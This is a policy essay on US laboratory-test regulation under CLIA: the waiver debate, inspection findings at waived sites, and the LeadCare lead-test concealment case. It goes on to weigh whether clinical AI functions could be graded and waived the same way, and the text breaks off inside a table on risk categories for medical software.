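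Test makers thought this defied Congress. Boiani and Gerson argue that the only question for a waiver is whether the extra rules for full laboratories make a test safer. If trained and untrained people get the same results, the rules don't improve safety, and keeping the test out of clinics means the same errors happen in a laboratory instead. Patients also lose the chance to get a result during their visit. Boiani and Gerson cite an estimate from HIV care that about a third of patients never come back for test results. They also argue that a stricter accuracy standard would not fix the problems that government surveys had found at waived sites, such as staff not reading the instructions.

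After the Cures Act, Mullen, in *CDRH Issues Draft CLIA Waiver Guidances*, understood section 3057 as replacing proof against a gold standard with a comparison of trained and untrained users. FDA read it more narrowly. In its new draft, *Select Updates for Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA)* (2017), it used "accurate" as laboratory science does, to mean close to an accepted reference value. A manufacturer could rely on comparing the two groups only if it had already compared the test in trained hands with a reference or traceable method. Without that link, FDA argued, the comparison could not show how likely a wrong result was.

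Makers could not always rely on the review before sale to supply the link. FDA explained that, for moderate-risk tests, this review asks whether the new test performs as well as a "predicate", a similar device already on the market, and may not involve a reference method. FDA also warned that using two comparisons in a row adds their uncertainties together. It preferred a direct comparison even for tests that had already passed the first stage.

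Medtech Insight's *The Meaning Of 'Accurate'* reported that industry groups said FDA had misread Congress again. Boiani, now writing for the Coalition for CLIA Waiver Reform, gave the makers' position in a comment quoted by MedTech Dive (2018). He argued that a simple test that gives trained and untrained users comparable results "is entitled to a waiver".

Laboratory professionals worry more broadly about what happens after a waiver. ADLM points to studies in which many sites that test close to the patient performed tests incorrectly, and it wants every laboratory, waived or not, to have procedures that support reliable results. These findings weaken the makers' assumption that a well-run comparison before the waiver shows how people will perform afterwards, though they don't settle what "accurate" means in the statute.

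FDA issued another draft in 2018 with more study designs, and test makers were much happier with it. The final 2020 version recommends design 1 for most tests. FDA reasoned that studies done before sale generally include data on accuracy in trained hands, but in 2017 it had stressed that those studies might not include a comparison with a reference method. Both statements can be true, but tests whose studies lacked that comparison are a concern.

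### A test that is wrong in everyone's hands

A badly calibrated haemoglobin meter could read 20% low and still be so easy to use that trained and untrained operators get identical readings. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia in a woman who is not pregnant if her haemoglobin is below 12 grams per decilitre. With this meter, a woman whose true level is 14 would get a reading of 11.2 and could be wrongly diagnosed.

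| True value | Trained operator's reading | Untrained operator's reading | Difference between operators | Diagnosis from the meter | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0 | Not anaemic | Not anaemic |
| 13.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 | Anaemic | Not anaemic |
| 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | Anaemic | Not anaemic |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | Anaemic | Anaemic |

The operators agree on every reading and every diagnosis, and they are wrong about two of the four women. A study using design 1 would find perfect agreement. Adding more patients, sites or operators would not help, because the difference between the two groups would still be zero. In general:

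untrained operators' error = trained operators' error + difference between the two groups

Design 1 measures only the difference between untrained and trained operators. The estimate of the trained operators' error has to come from earlier evidence, and for this meter that error is the whole problem.

Comparing the meter with a good reference method before it went on sale would have caught the fault. With a margin of 7%, a woman whose true value is 13.5 should get a reading between about 12.6 and 14.4, but the meter gives 10.8. If the maker compared the meter only with a predicate, and that older meter also read 20% low, the two would agree and the comparison would miss the fault.

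The 2008 study design would catch the fault too, since it compared untrained operators' results with those of a better method. So would design 4, if the established method is good. FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020) notes that a weaker comparison method may show only how a test performs relative to that method. FDA generally accepts a predicate as the comparison where no accepted method exists. Design 3 would probably miss the fault, because flex and usability studies check whether mishandling a test changes its results, and this meter is wrong even when handled perfectly.

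The makers are right that sending these women to a full laboratory with the same meter would not have given them better results that day. But the error might last longer at a waived site, which need not do proficiency testing. A full laboratory must do it, and a programme that graded the laboratory against other methods could expose a reading 20% too low. A programme that graded it only against other users of the same meter could miss the error in the same way as design 1. Low readings are also a danger, as the later trouble with the LeadCare blood lead tests showed. A waiver based on agreement between users is only as sound as the earlier evidence of accuracy, so FDA has to judge whether that evidence is good enough before it accepts design 1.

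## What was found after tests were waived

Once a waived test is on sale, its reliability depends on staff in ordinary clinics following the instructions and on the device measuring what it should. Between 1999 and 2004, inspectors visited several thousand sites that ran waived tests. Many did not follow the manufacturer's instructions, which is CLIA's one rule for waived testing, but nobody checked how often patients got wrong results. LeadCare, a family of blood lead tests, had a fault that could make readings too low even when operators followed the instructions, and the maker hid the problem.

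### The visits of 1999 to 2001

By the late 1990s, visits prompted by complaints had found enough problems at waived sites that Colorado and Ohio decided to find out how common they were. According to CMS's *Visiting CLIA Certificate of Waiver Laboratories*, the two states inspected a random sample of 200 sites with certificates of waiver or of provider-performed microscopy, after notifying each site.

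The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Enrollment and Certification Processes in the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments Program* (2001) reports that 56% of the sites in Colorado and 45% of those in Ohio broke CLIA's rules. Some waived sites did not have the instructions, and others had them but did not follow them. About 10% of the Ohio sites were running tests that their certificates did not allow.

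Colorado's inspectors also looked at waived tests in laboratories with full certificates. They found that 40% of these laboratories failed to follow the instructions for their waived tests, though they had expected few problems. The laboratories had qualified staff, so a lack of training cannot be the only reason for misuse. They were inspected every two years, but routine inspections did not cover waived tests, and people may take less care over work that nobody checks.

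The Inspector General's staff surveyed laboratory inspectors in every state, and about 90% of the state agencies considered the lack of routine visits a weakness. Inspectors might be expected to favour inspection, but billing records also suggested a problem. In a 5% sample of Medicare claims from 1999, Medicare had refused to pay about 1,700 of some 13,000 waived sites for tests that their certificates did not cover. A refused claim may only be a clerical mistake, so the 13% figure does not show how many sites ran such tests.

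CMS then repeated the exercise in eight more states. Between November 2000 and January 2001, inspectors visited 436 sites, 270 of which ran waived tests. Howerton and colleagues later described these pilot visits as a random sample, but CMS had told the states to pick a variety of urban and rural sites. The results therefore represent the nation less reliably than the random samples in Colorado and Ohio represent those states.

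Of the 270 sites, 86 (32%) did not have the current instructions and 44 (16%) had them but did not follow them. CMS's headline figure of about half is based on these counts, but the same document elsewhere gives a total of 173 sites (64%), so the exact number is uncertain. CMS also found that 53 sites (20%) did not run the quality control samples their instructions required.

Inspectors found that some sites cut urine dipsticks into pieces to make them last longer, and did the same with the cards that detect hidden blood in stool. This changed the proportions of reagent and specimen, which made the results unreliable. Other sites combined expired parts from different kits. One site ran its control samples but did nothing when the readings fell outside the expected range. Inspectors reported that most sites wanted to do the right thing and willingly changed their habits once someone explained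 the problem. They did not judge any of the sites an immediate danger to patients.

CMS also compared the three states that licensed laboratories themselves, on top of the federal rules, with the five that did not.

| Finding | States with licensing (108 sites) | States without (162 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| No current instructions | 17% | 42% |
| Did not follow instructions | 5% | 24% |
| Skipped controls that the instructions required | 6% | 28% |
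| Did not train testing staff | 10% | 4% |
| Took part in proficiency testing by choice | 10% | 1% |

CMS concluded that states with licensing had at least five times fewer problems. The difference was that large for some lapses, such as not following instructions, but it was about two and a half times for missing instructions. The states without licensing also differed greatly. In Arizona, 25 of the 32 sites did not follow their instructions, while inspectors in Iowa found no such sites among 37. New York accounted for 39 of the 86 sites without current instructions. Gaps this wide within one survey suggest that inspectors in different states applied different standards. Licensing may well help, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

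### The visits of 2002 to 2004

In April 2002 CMS began visiting about 2% of waived sites a year in all 50 states. By November 2004 about 150 inspectors had visited 4,214 sites, nearly half of them doctors' offices. Howerton and colleagues published the results.

| What inspectors recorded | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Testing staff had changed in the past 12 months | 43% |
| No log of the tests performed | 31% |
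| Did not routinely check the instructions for changes | 21% (of the 3,317 sites visited in 2003 and 2004) |
| Skipped controls that the instructions specified | 21% |
| Reported results in the wrong terms or units | 18% |
| No current instructions | 12% |
| Used tests or controls past their expiry dates | 6% |
| Skipped a follow-up test that the instructions called for | 6% |
| Ran tests that were not waived | 5% |

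Most of the unauthorised tests were microscope examinations, which take more skill than any waived test. Some sites were running glucose tolerance tests, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, on ordinary glucose meters whose instructions do not cover that use.

Nurses made up 46% of the people doing the tests, medical assistants 25%, and trained laboratory staff only 2%. Nine in ten sites said that they trained new operators. In one study of the north-western states, 77% of training took a day or less, and in another, new staff most often learned from another employee. At a site where the staff change every year or two, a mistake can pass from one employee to the next without anyone checking the written instructions.

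The share of sites without current instructions seems to have fallen, from 32% in the eight-state pilot to 14% in the 2002 visits (Hassan and Perfetto, 2004, *CMS Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project FY 2002*) and 12% over the three years to 2004. Lusky (2005), in *Pulling waived tests back to safety's shore*, reported that the visits appeared to be working. But inspectors went to different sites each year, so the visits could hardly have improved the sites inspected later, except by word of mouth. New York also raised the pilot figure, which was 22% without that state. The share of sites that skipped required controls stayed about the same, at 20% in the pilot and 21% in the later visits.

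CDC also paid for three laboratory networks to report on waived testing between 1999 and 2003. The network run from Washington State covered about 650 laboratories in four states, and the one in Arkansas covered about 600 laboratories and 94 local health units. Both used mailed questionnaires. New York's network sent people to observe about 600 sites and read their records. The three networks found much the same lapses as CMS, which makes it less likely that the CMS results were due only to how inspectors chose their sites.

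Howerton (2004), in *CDC Update*, presented figures from New York to the government's laboratory advisers. Unlike the CMS visits, these figures allow a comparison between sites that had a formal tie to a state-licensed laboratory and sites that worked alone.

| Lapse | Tied to a licensed laboratory (155 sites) | On their own (452 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks that staff were competent | 10% | 40% |
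| No monitoring of control results | 8% | 36% |
| No proficiency testing | 39% | 88% |

Sites with an expert to call on did far better on all three measures. Better-run clinics may be more likely to partner with a licensed laboratory, so the partnership may not explain all of the difference.

### How often were the results wrong?

Howerton and colleagues warned readers against generalising from the 2002 to 2004 visits. Inspectors chose the sites, partly for convenience, and the sites could refuse, though few did. Many inspectors filled in the forms and interpreted the questions differently, and some of the questions changed after the first year. Sites also knew about the visits in advance and had time to prepare, so the true rate of lapses could be higher than the published one.

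A more serious limit is that inspectors recorded what people did, but nobody checked whether the results were right. A lapse in procedure does not always produce a wrong answer. A strip one week past its expiry date may still work perfectly, and the maker's flex studies may have tested that lapse. But someone who cuts a dipstick in half is probably doing something no maker ever tested. Hassan and Perfetto say only that if a site departs from the instructions, no data prove that the kit will perform as intended.

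If 21% of the 105,138 waived sites in 2004 skipped required controls, as 21% of the visited sites did, about 22,000 sites would have had no warning of a bad kit. If one in a hundred of those sites had a bad kit at any given time, about 220 would have been giving patients unreliable results without knowing it. If one in ten thousand did, the number would have been about two. Nobody had measured the rate of bad kits or the harm they did.

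Proficiency testing could have measured accuracy directly, but waived sites do not have to take part, and only 7% of those that inspectors visited in 2002 did. The existing comparisons are therefore between inspected laboratories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied those laboratories in *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006). It found that proficiency testing results were the only available data that could be used to compare laboratory quality fairly across inspecting bodies. The results from 1999 to 2003 suggested that hospital laboratories might not have improved. Doctors' offices seemed to have improved, but GAO warned that this could be misleading because many of them were no longer inspected. If the weaker offices had left the inspected group, the average score would have risen without any office getting better.

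GAO's findings also make it hard to treat inspected laboratories as a sound standard for judging waived ones. Most inspections were announced, some inspectors failed to record serious faults because they saw their job as teaching, and CMS rarely penalised laboratories, even those that repeated the same serious fault. COLA, a private body that inspects many doctors' laboratories, disputed GAO's conclusions. CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* (2006) quotes its chief executive as saying that serious faults had generally declined at laboratories it inspected repeatedly. This is some evidence that regular inspection works, but COLA sells inspections, and the laboratories may simply have become better at preparing for them.

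Evidence of harm to patients is mostly anecdotal. Hassan and Perfetto reported that a nursing-home patient died in April 2002 after a glucose result was incorrectly reported. Inspectors were following up a complaint at the time, and the home was not part of the planned visits. Lusky reported that it was difficult to interest clinicians in the problem because few published studies linked bad results from waived tests to harm.

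### Education instead of new rules

In 2001 the Inspector General recommended that CMS teach the directors of waived sites about the rules, make applicants list the tests they planned to run, and use refused Medicare claims to alert inspectors. The Inspector General also recommended that CMS inspect some waived sites at random each year if the eight-state pilot confirmed the early results. CMS adopted the yearly visits but made them educational. Inspectors announced the visits, offered advice and left a list of good practices. They took formal action only if they found a danger to patients or tests the site's certificate didn't cover.

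The government's advisory committee asked for a guide to good practice in February 2004, and CDC published its recommendations in November 2005. CDC recommended that each site name a person responsible for testing. It also recommended that a new operator read the instructions, watch a demonstration, and then run the test while the trainer watches. Its advice on when to run control samples is close to the minimum that FDA suggests to test makers.

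Some of the advice is meant to prevent small mistakes. Staff should write "positive" or "negative" instead of plus and minus signs, because it is easy to turn a minus into a plus. A site should also choose one person to deal with sales representatives. Otherwise, an employee may use a free sample kit on patients without realising that it is a different test with different instructions. The recommendations are sensible, but sites have to follow only those that a test's own instructions already require.

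Supporters of this approach argued that most lapses came from ignorance. Lusky quotes Paula Garrott, who helped write the recommendations, as saying that staff often "don't know that they don't know good lab practices". Inspecting more than 100,000 sites would also have cost a great deal, and CMS had kept certificate fees low because waived sites did not need routine visits. CMS also had evidence that teaching worked. States went back to 82 of the sites in the eight-state pilot and found improvement at about 74%. After the 2002 visits, inspectors returned to 55 sites and found improvement at 96%.

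These figures are less encouraging than they look. The states chose which pilot sites to revisit and had no agreed definition of improvement. In New York, which made the most return visits, only a quarter of the sites had carried out all the recommendations, and 29% had carried out none. An inspector who might come back had also taught the sites in person, so their progress is weak evidence of the effect of a CDC document that people were left to read on their own. Judy Yost, who ran the CMS laboratory division, told Lusky that "nothing replaces the on-site visits". Erika Ammirati, a consultant to test makers, thought that sites improved after an inspection, whether out of fear, anger or loathing.

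Staff turnover was another reason to doubt that a single lesson would last. Maryland inspected some waived sites under its own law, and its officials told the Inspector General that repeated visits brought sites into compliance but that problems often returned when staff changed. Nationally, 43% of sites had new testing staff each year, so education would have to be ongoing.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, argued that no test meets the legal definition of a waived test, because even a badly stored dipstick can miss a sign of kidney disease or cancer. Its accreditation scheme therefore did not distinguish waived tests from others. FDA waived the rapid HIV test but restricted its sale to sites that had a quality assurance programme and gave their staff some training. The government can use such conditions to add requirements for one risky waived test without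 changing the rules for the others.

According to Scott's *The Labs No One Inspects*, CMS drafted a law in 2011 to allow routine oversight of waived sites, but it went no further. In 2016 CMS ended even the 2% visits to concentrate on microscopy sites. ADLM's *Modernization of CLIA* calls on CMS to resume them and notes that no one has comprehensively studied testing at waived sites. The national figures above therefore date from 2004 at the latest, and the number of waived sites has more than doubled since.

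### LeadCare

In 2005 Jared Schwartz, co-chair of the group that drafted the recommendations, told Lusky that the tests were "solid in their performance" and that the problem was how people used them. The inspection findings fit that view, but inspectors had not been checking the devices.

Magellan Diagnostics, a company in Massachusetts, made devices that measure lead in blood. Lead can cause permanent harm, especially in young children, and the CDC considers no level safe. People used the LeadCare II device mostly on blood from a finger prick, which is its waived use, and the LeadCare Ultra mostly on venous blood, which is drawn from a vein in the arm. LeadCare II accounted for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States between 2013 and 2017. Both devices could give falsely low readings on venous blood. The account below comes mainly from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District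 of Massachusetts' *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | While FDA is reviewing LeadCare Ultra, Magellan learns that it can read falsely low. The company's tests that year point to the same fault in LeadCare II with venous blood. |
| Late 2013 | Magellan puts LeadCare Ultra on sale without telling FDA or customers. |
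| August 2014 | Customers discover the fault for themselves and complain. |
| November 2014 | Magellan writes to LeadCare Ultra customers, advising them to wait 24 hours before testing a sample. |
| April 2015 | Magellan tells FDA about the fault in LeadCare Ultra. |
| November 2016 | Magellan tells FDA about the fault in LeadCare II. |
| 2017 | A recall covers the use of all LeadCare devices on venous blood. FDA warns the public and recommends that doctors retest some patients. |

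Federal rules required Magellan to report the fault within 30 days of the customers' complaints, but the company took almost eight months. Raymond (2025) reported that Meridian bought Magellan for $66 million in 2016, the year Magellan finally told FDA about its more widely used device.

The criminal cases took several more years. Magellan pleaded guilty in June 2024 to two counts of selling a misbranded medical device. *Magellan Diagnostics Pleads Guilty to Criminal FDCA Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, lists a fine of $28.1 million in the plea agreement, but in October the court set the fine at $21.8 million. The company also had to forfeit $10.9 million and pay at least $9.3 million to patients. Prosecutors said tens of thousands of children and other patients had received inaccurately low results.

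A grand jury indicted three former Magellan Diagnostics executives in 2023, and they pleaded guilty in March 2025. *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Plead Guilty to False Statements*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, lists maximum sentences of three years in prison for each misbranding charge and five for false statements. None of the three went to prison. According to the office's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and FDCA*, Judge Patti Saris sentenced the former chief executive, Amy Winslow, to a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine in October 2025. The former chief operating officer got nine months of home detention, and the former head of quality and regulatory affairs got a year of probation, half of it in home detention.

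Prosecutors described a fault with venous blood, and the recall covered that use, so the case does not show that waived fingerstick tests were wrong. The fault could still have harmed children whose first test was a finger prick. Doctors often confirm a high fingerstick result with venous blood, in case lead on the skin has contaminated the first sample. If the venous test read falsely low, the doctor might have dismissed a correct fingerstick result.

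Magellan's letter advised customers to wait 24 hours before testing, but the FDA-approved instructions told them to test at once. Departing from the instructions would have made the test high complexity, so customers had to choose between following the rules and following the maker's best advice. CLIA's reliance on the instructions assumes that they are right and that the maker corrects them openly when they are not.

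### Misuse and defects need different checks

Cutting a dipstick in half is operator misuse, because the test would have worked if the person had followed the instructions. A lead test that reads low even when the operator follows the instructions has a device defect. The patient gets a wrong result either way, but detecting the two problems requires different checks.

| Check | Operator misuse | Device defect |
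|---|---|---|
| Site visit | An inspector can see the bad habit and correct it on the spot. | An inspector sees a site that is following its instructions. |
| Control samples at the site | The operator may get a warning if the misuse affects the control too, but many sites skip controls. | The operator gets a warning only if the control material triggers the fault. |
| Proficiency testing | The programme may spot a site whose answers differ from the others. | The programme can spot the fault if it grades against other methods and its samples behave like patients' blood. |
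| Split samples on two methods | The laboratory learns that a result is wrong, though not why. | The laboratory sees the same error again and again. |
| The maker's reports to FDA | FDA may learn of mistakes that customers report to the maker. | FDA learns of the fault if the maker is honest. |

An inspector who visited a LeadCare site in 2014 with the CMS checklist would probably have passed it. The site could have had the current instructions, followed them and run every control. Proficiency testing might also have missed the fault, because Magellan's advice to wait 24 hours implied that older samples gave better readings, and a proficiency sample would normally have spent longer than that in the post. The prosecutors did not explain how customers noticed the problem in August 2014. Customers may have tested the same blood twice, or sent part of it to another laboratory. A clinic that tested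 each sample once and accepted the result would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Misuse and design faults also spread differently. Misuse varies from site to site, so some readings will be too high and others too low, and one clinic's bad habit affects only its own patients. A design fault pushes readings in the same direction wherever people use the device in the same way. It is therefore easier to find by pooling results from many sites and comparing them with another method, but waived sites have no duty to send anyone their results for that purpose. In the LeadCare case, the company with the best evidence of the fault also had the most to lose by reporting it.

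## The case for sorting AI functions the same way

Several groups have proposed CLIA as a model for governing AI in medicine. They mostly want to copy the duties of the one in ten laboratory sites that hold a full certificate, such as having a director who answers for the results and continually checking that each test still works. They say little about the waiver, which covers most sites, so the case for an AI waiver has to be made separately.

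### What the proposals borrow

Daniel Herman, a pathologist who directs a hospital laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, published a commentary with Jenna Reece and Gary Weissman in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2024. According to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, they argued that the FDA's review of a product before sale is not enough for AI. Patients differ from place to place, and hospitals change how they define items in their records, so a system that works in one hospital may do worse in another or get worse over time. Many academic hospitals also build their own AI systems, and Weissman said most of these hospitals consider their systems exempt from FDA oversight.

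Herman and his colleagues would fill the gap by applying the practices of clinical laboratories to AI. Someone at each hospital would be responsible for its AI systems, as a laboratory director is for tests. Staff would verify that each system works on their own patients, keep checking it, and document their work. Herman wants the companies that host clinical AI to share the responsibility, because an individual clinician can't foresee every way a tool might fail when its workings are hidden.

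About a week earlier, as Penn LDI notes, a team led from three other universities (Utah, Duke and Texas) had made a similar proposal. The team compared the quality management CLIA requires with what clinical AI needs, found that the two overlap, and suggested changes to make the law fit clinical AI. In the team's view, a CLIA-like scheme would add to central regulation by holding institutions and professionals accountable for quality over time.

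The laboratory association ADLM goes furthest in claiming a role for its own members. Its *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (July 2026) calls for laboratories to be "foundational governance and operational partners" in healthcare AI. ADLM recommends that every institution test AI systems on its own patients before using them, including systems bought from a vendor, and keep monitoring them afterwards. ADLM also wants an equivalent of proficiency testing, in which outside bodies would grade AI systems and compare institutions. It had already proposed CLIA to FDA as a model in November 2025. According to the laboratory news service Dark Daily, ADLM has also urged federal policymakers to write AI into the CLIA regulations.

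| Feature of CLIA | Herman and colleagues | ADLM |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who answers for the results | Yes | Yes, a governance body of qualified people |
| Local checks before use | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing checks | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review | Yes, as one of CLIA's strengths | Yes, modelled on proficiency testing |
| Waiver | Described, but not requested for AI | Lighter oversight for low-risk tools, with people still accountable |

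There is good evidence that hospitals need the first four. A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no procedure for finding bias. It also describes models whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70 once hospitals started using them. (AUC measures how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that monitoring was underdeveloped and that the people doing it were borrowing ideas from aviation and car maintenance. One of them wanted "essentially a car service manual" for AI models, and hospitals already have something similar for laboratory tests in CLIA.

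None of this evidence supports a waiver. If anything, it suggests that hospitals with expert staff are failing to check their AI, and a waiver would extend use to places with no experts. The proposal closest to a waiver is in a letter ADLM sent to HHS in February 2026, which suggests that lower-risk tools "may warrant a more streamlined oversight process". But ADLM would choose those tools by how much harm they could do, whereas CLIA scores tests by how hard they are to run. In its July report, ADLM also insists on human accountability "regardless of the degree of automation".

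Laboratory professionals would gain work and influence if hospitals adopted their methods, but nothing from a category that did not involve them. That may explain why they have concentrated on the supervised half of the law. They may also have seen enough problems with the waived half that they do not want to recommend it.

### The case for a waiver

Expert time is scarce, and a waiver would let experts spend it where they are most useful. Suppose a group of clinics uses two AI functions. One produces 900 results a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while the other produces 100 a day and gets one in ten wrong. The clinics have one doctor who can check 100 results a day. For simplicity, assume that she spots every error in the results she checks.

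| What the doctor checks | Errors made per day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result in ten from each function | 10.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Every result from the error-prone function | 10.9 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

She catches about nine times as many errors by leaving the reliable function alone. But this depends on the clinics knowing which function is reliable. If the supposedly reliable one gets one result in 20 wrong, it makes 45 errors a day that nobody is looking for. If she checked one in ten of its results, she would find four or five errors a day and soon realise that the rating was wrong.

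A waiver could also widen access. A rural clinic with no eye specialist nearby cannot easily screen diabetic patients for eye disease if a specialist has to approve every result. If a nurse could run the screening alone, patients would get an answer during the visit. The same reasoning applies to routine prescription renewals, which Utah has begun to let an AI system handle. A system that makes some mistakes may still help people who would otherwise go without, unless a false all-clear stops them from seeking care they would have sought.

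Sorting AI functions this way would give developers a reason to design out errors. A laboratory test has a better chance of a waiver if the device locks when a strip has expired, and a waiver allows the test to be used at the roughly 255,000 sites that can run only waived tests. An AI developer could similarly make its system reject blurred photographs, or limit a chatbot to a few complaints and refer everyone else to a nurse. If the law requires a doctor's approval whatever the design, the developer has much less to gain from such safeguards. But a developer with a waiver to protect also has a reason to keep quiet about faults, as Magellan did with its lead tests.

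The laboratory argument for waivers only partly applies to AI. Boiani and Gerson argued that if trained and untrained people get the same results from a test, keeping it in full laboratories makes nobody safer. In a laboratory, the trained person mainly prevents mistakes in running the test, whereas an expert supervising AI usually reviews the answer and can overrule it. A nurse and a doctor may get the same answer from an AI system, but the doctor may recognise that it is wrong. To justify lifting supervision, a study would therefore have to compare the AI system alone with the AI system plus an expert who checks it, rather than only comparing two kinds of operator.

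### The argument in five premises

Put as carefully as possible, the argument for sorting AI functions as CLIA sorts tests is:

1. An authority can name an AI function and set its limits.
2. It can rate, before release, how difficult the function is to use correctly.
3. A function with a low rating produces few errors in unskilled hands.
4. The function people use stays the same as the one the authority approved.
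5. If errors occur after release, someone notices them.

If all five premises are true, the authority can safely let ordinary people use the low-rated functions alone and reserve expert supervision for the rest. CLIA has an arrangement to support each premise, though some of these arrangements are stronger than others.

| Premise | What supports it for laboratory tests | What could undermine it for AI |
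|---|---|---|
| The function has a name and limits | The instructions and equipment define the test | People can ask a general chatbot about anything |
| Its difficulty can be rated beforehand | Seven criteria, graded from the package insert | The criteria may measure the wrong kind of difficulty |
| A low rating means few errors | For a waiver, studies with untrained operators or evidence from flex and usability studies | An easy system may give wrong answers that look right |
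| It stays the same | A test that someone modifies becomes high complexity | Developers update their models, and patients change |
| Someone notices errors | Control samples in the instructions, complaints, makers' reports | The user may have nothing to compare the answer with |

Laboratory law is weakest on the last premise, that someone checks for errors after release. Waived sites do not have to take part in proficiency testing, and the fault in the LeadCare tests went unreported for years. Yet the argument depends heavily on this premise. If an authority can't define a function's limits, it can discover that when the developer applies and refuse approval. But if functions with low ratings turn out to make many errors, or a function changes after approval, the authority will learn of it only if someone is looking for errors. A weak check after release therefore makes a mistake about any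 of the other premises more harmful.

The third premise is also where the two meanings of "simple" can differ. A test strip is simple to operate and simple in what it does, but an AI function may be simple to operate because the system has taken over the difficult work.

### Two AI functions on the laboratory scorecard

Grading two AI functions on CLIA's seven criteria shows the problem. One is an autonomous retinal-screening device, of a kind already tested in a clinical trial. An assistant photographs the back of a diabetic patient's eyes, and software reports whether there are signs of disease that call for a specialist. No specialist looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result. The other is a chatbot that anyone can use to discuss any symptom. It responds with follow-up questions, then with possible causes and advice on whether to see a doctor. The grades are illustrative.

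| Criterion | Retinal-screening device | Grade | Symptom chatbot | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learned on the job | 1 | None beyond everyday language | 1 |
| Training and experience | A short course on the camera | 1 | None | 1 |
| Reagents and materials | None that need special handling | 1 | None | 1 |
| Operational steps | Aim the camera and retake poor pictures | 2 | Type and read | 1 |
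| Control materials | Stored photographs with known answers, which test the software but not the camera | 2 | None that cover every symptom | 3 |
| Troubleshooting | Follow the message on the screen | 1 | Ask again | 1 |
| Interpretation and judgement | Read one of a few fixed results | 1 | Read advice in plain language | 1 |
| **Total** | Moderate complexity | **9** | Moderate complexity | **9** |

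Both functions score 9, well below the limit of 12 and one point above the blood analyser with its sealed cartridges. But the chatbot's software exercises far more judgement than the device's. The device has to determine whether a photograph is clear enough and whether it shows disease. The chatbot has to work out what the person means, choose what to ask next, weigh hundreds of possible conditions, judge how urgent the problem is and choose words that the person will understand. If a triage nurse did this work, it would probably score 3 each for knowledge, training and judgement, but those scores fall to 1 when the chatbot does it.

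HHS accepted the same effect in laboratory machines when it kept large blood-cell counters at moderate complexity. This was reasonable because a counter runs the same procedure on every sample, and FDA separately reviews how well the machine works. Chatbot conversations can each take a different course, so studying some of them reveals less about the others.

It is also unclear who the operator is. In a clinic, an assistant runs the test, a doctor interprets the result in light of the patient's history, and the patient hears from the doctor. A person using a symptom chatbot at home does all of these jobs. A reviewer who counted deciding whether to believe the advice as part of operating the chatbot might give it 3s for knowledge, training and interpretation, which would raise the total from 9 to 15, or high complexity. Whether the public could use the chatbot unsupervised would then depend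 on what the reviewer counted as operating it.

### Rewriting the criteria

One remedy is to grade the work the software takes over and the user's chances of noticing a mistake. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a scheme that grades medical software this way, with scores from 1 to 3 on several dimensions. Software earns a 1 for validation if its developers tested it on different equipment, at different centres and on different patients from those used in training, and a 3 if they tested it only on data from the same institution. On another dimension, it earns a 1 if people can easily oversee it and see how it works, and a 3 if its workings are hidden and no one can oversee it.

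The validation score is useful for deciding whether to lift supervision, but the oversight score is not, because an autonomous device would get a 3 for being autonomous. An authority that used the oversight score would be judging how much supervision a function needs partly by how much it already has.

The table below uses the idea of grading validation and turns each of CLIA's criteria into a question about the AI function. It assumes that the maker has tested the device in many clinics.

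| CLIA criterion | Question for an AI function | Earns a 1 | Earns a 3 | Device | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Who could spot a wrong answer? | Any user | Only a specialist | 3 | 3 |
| Training and experience | How varied were the tests? | Many sites, kinds of equipment and patients | One institution, or only some of the uses | 1 | 3 |
| Materials | What goes in? | One kind of input, which the system checks | Anything the user types | 1 | 3 |
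| Operational steps | How many decisions does the software make alone? | One or two | A chain, each depending on the last | 1 | 3 |
| Control materials | Are there cases with known answers? | Yes, for the whole function | None | 1 | 2 |
| Troubleshooting | What happens when it can't cope? | It stops and refers the user | It gives a plausible answer | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretation | What comes out? | One of a few fixed results | Open-ended advice | 1 | 3 |
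| **Total** | | | | **10** | **20** |

The new scale separates the two functions by ten points, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the criteria were chosen with these two examples in mind. To test the scale, an authority would have to score many functions and check whether those with high scores make more errors. The scale would also be less convenient than CLIA's. A reviewer can usually grade a laboratory test from its package insert, but several of the new questions can be answered only with the developer's test data.

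Adding up the grades still hides the high ones. The device totals only 10, because its other grades are low, even though only a specialist could spot a wrong answer. A high grade for that probably shouldn't rule out unsupervised use by itself, since the operator of a finger-prick HIV test can't spot a wrong answer either. But somebody else has to check, for example by regularly sending a sample of the photographs to a specialist. A sensible rule might require a particular safeguard for each 3, whatever the total.

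### Sorting by harm

The main alternative is to sort AI functions by how much damage a mistake could do. According to Lab Insights' *AI in the clinical lab*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, takes this approach to medical software. Its matrix sorts software into categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries, with Category IV having the highest risk.

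| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
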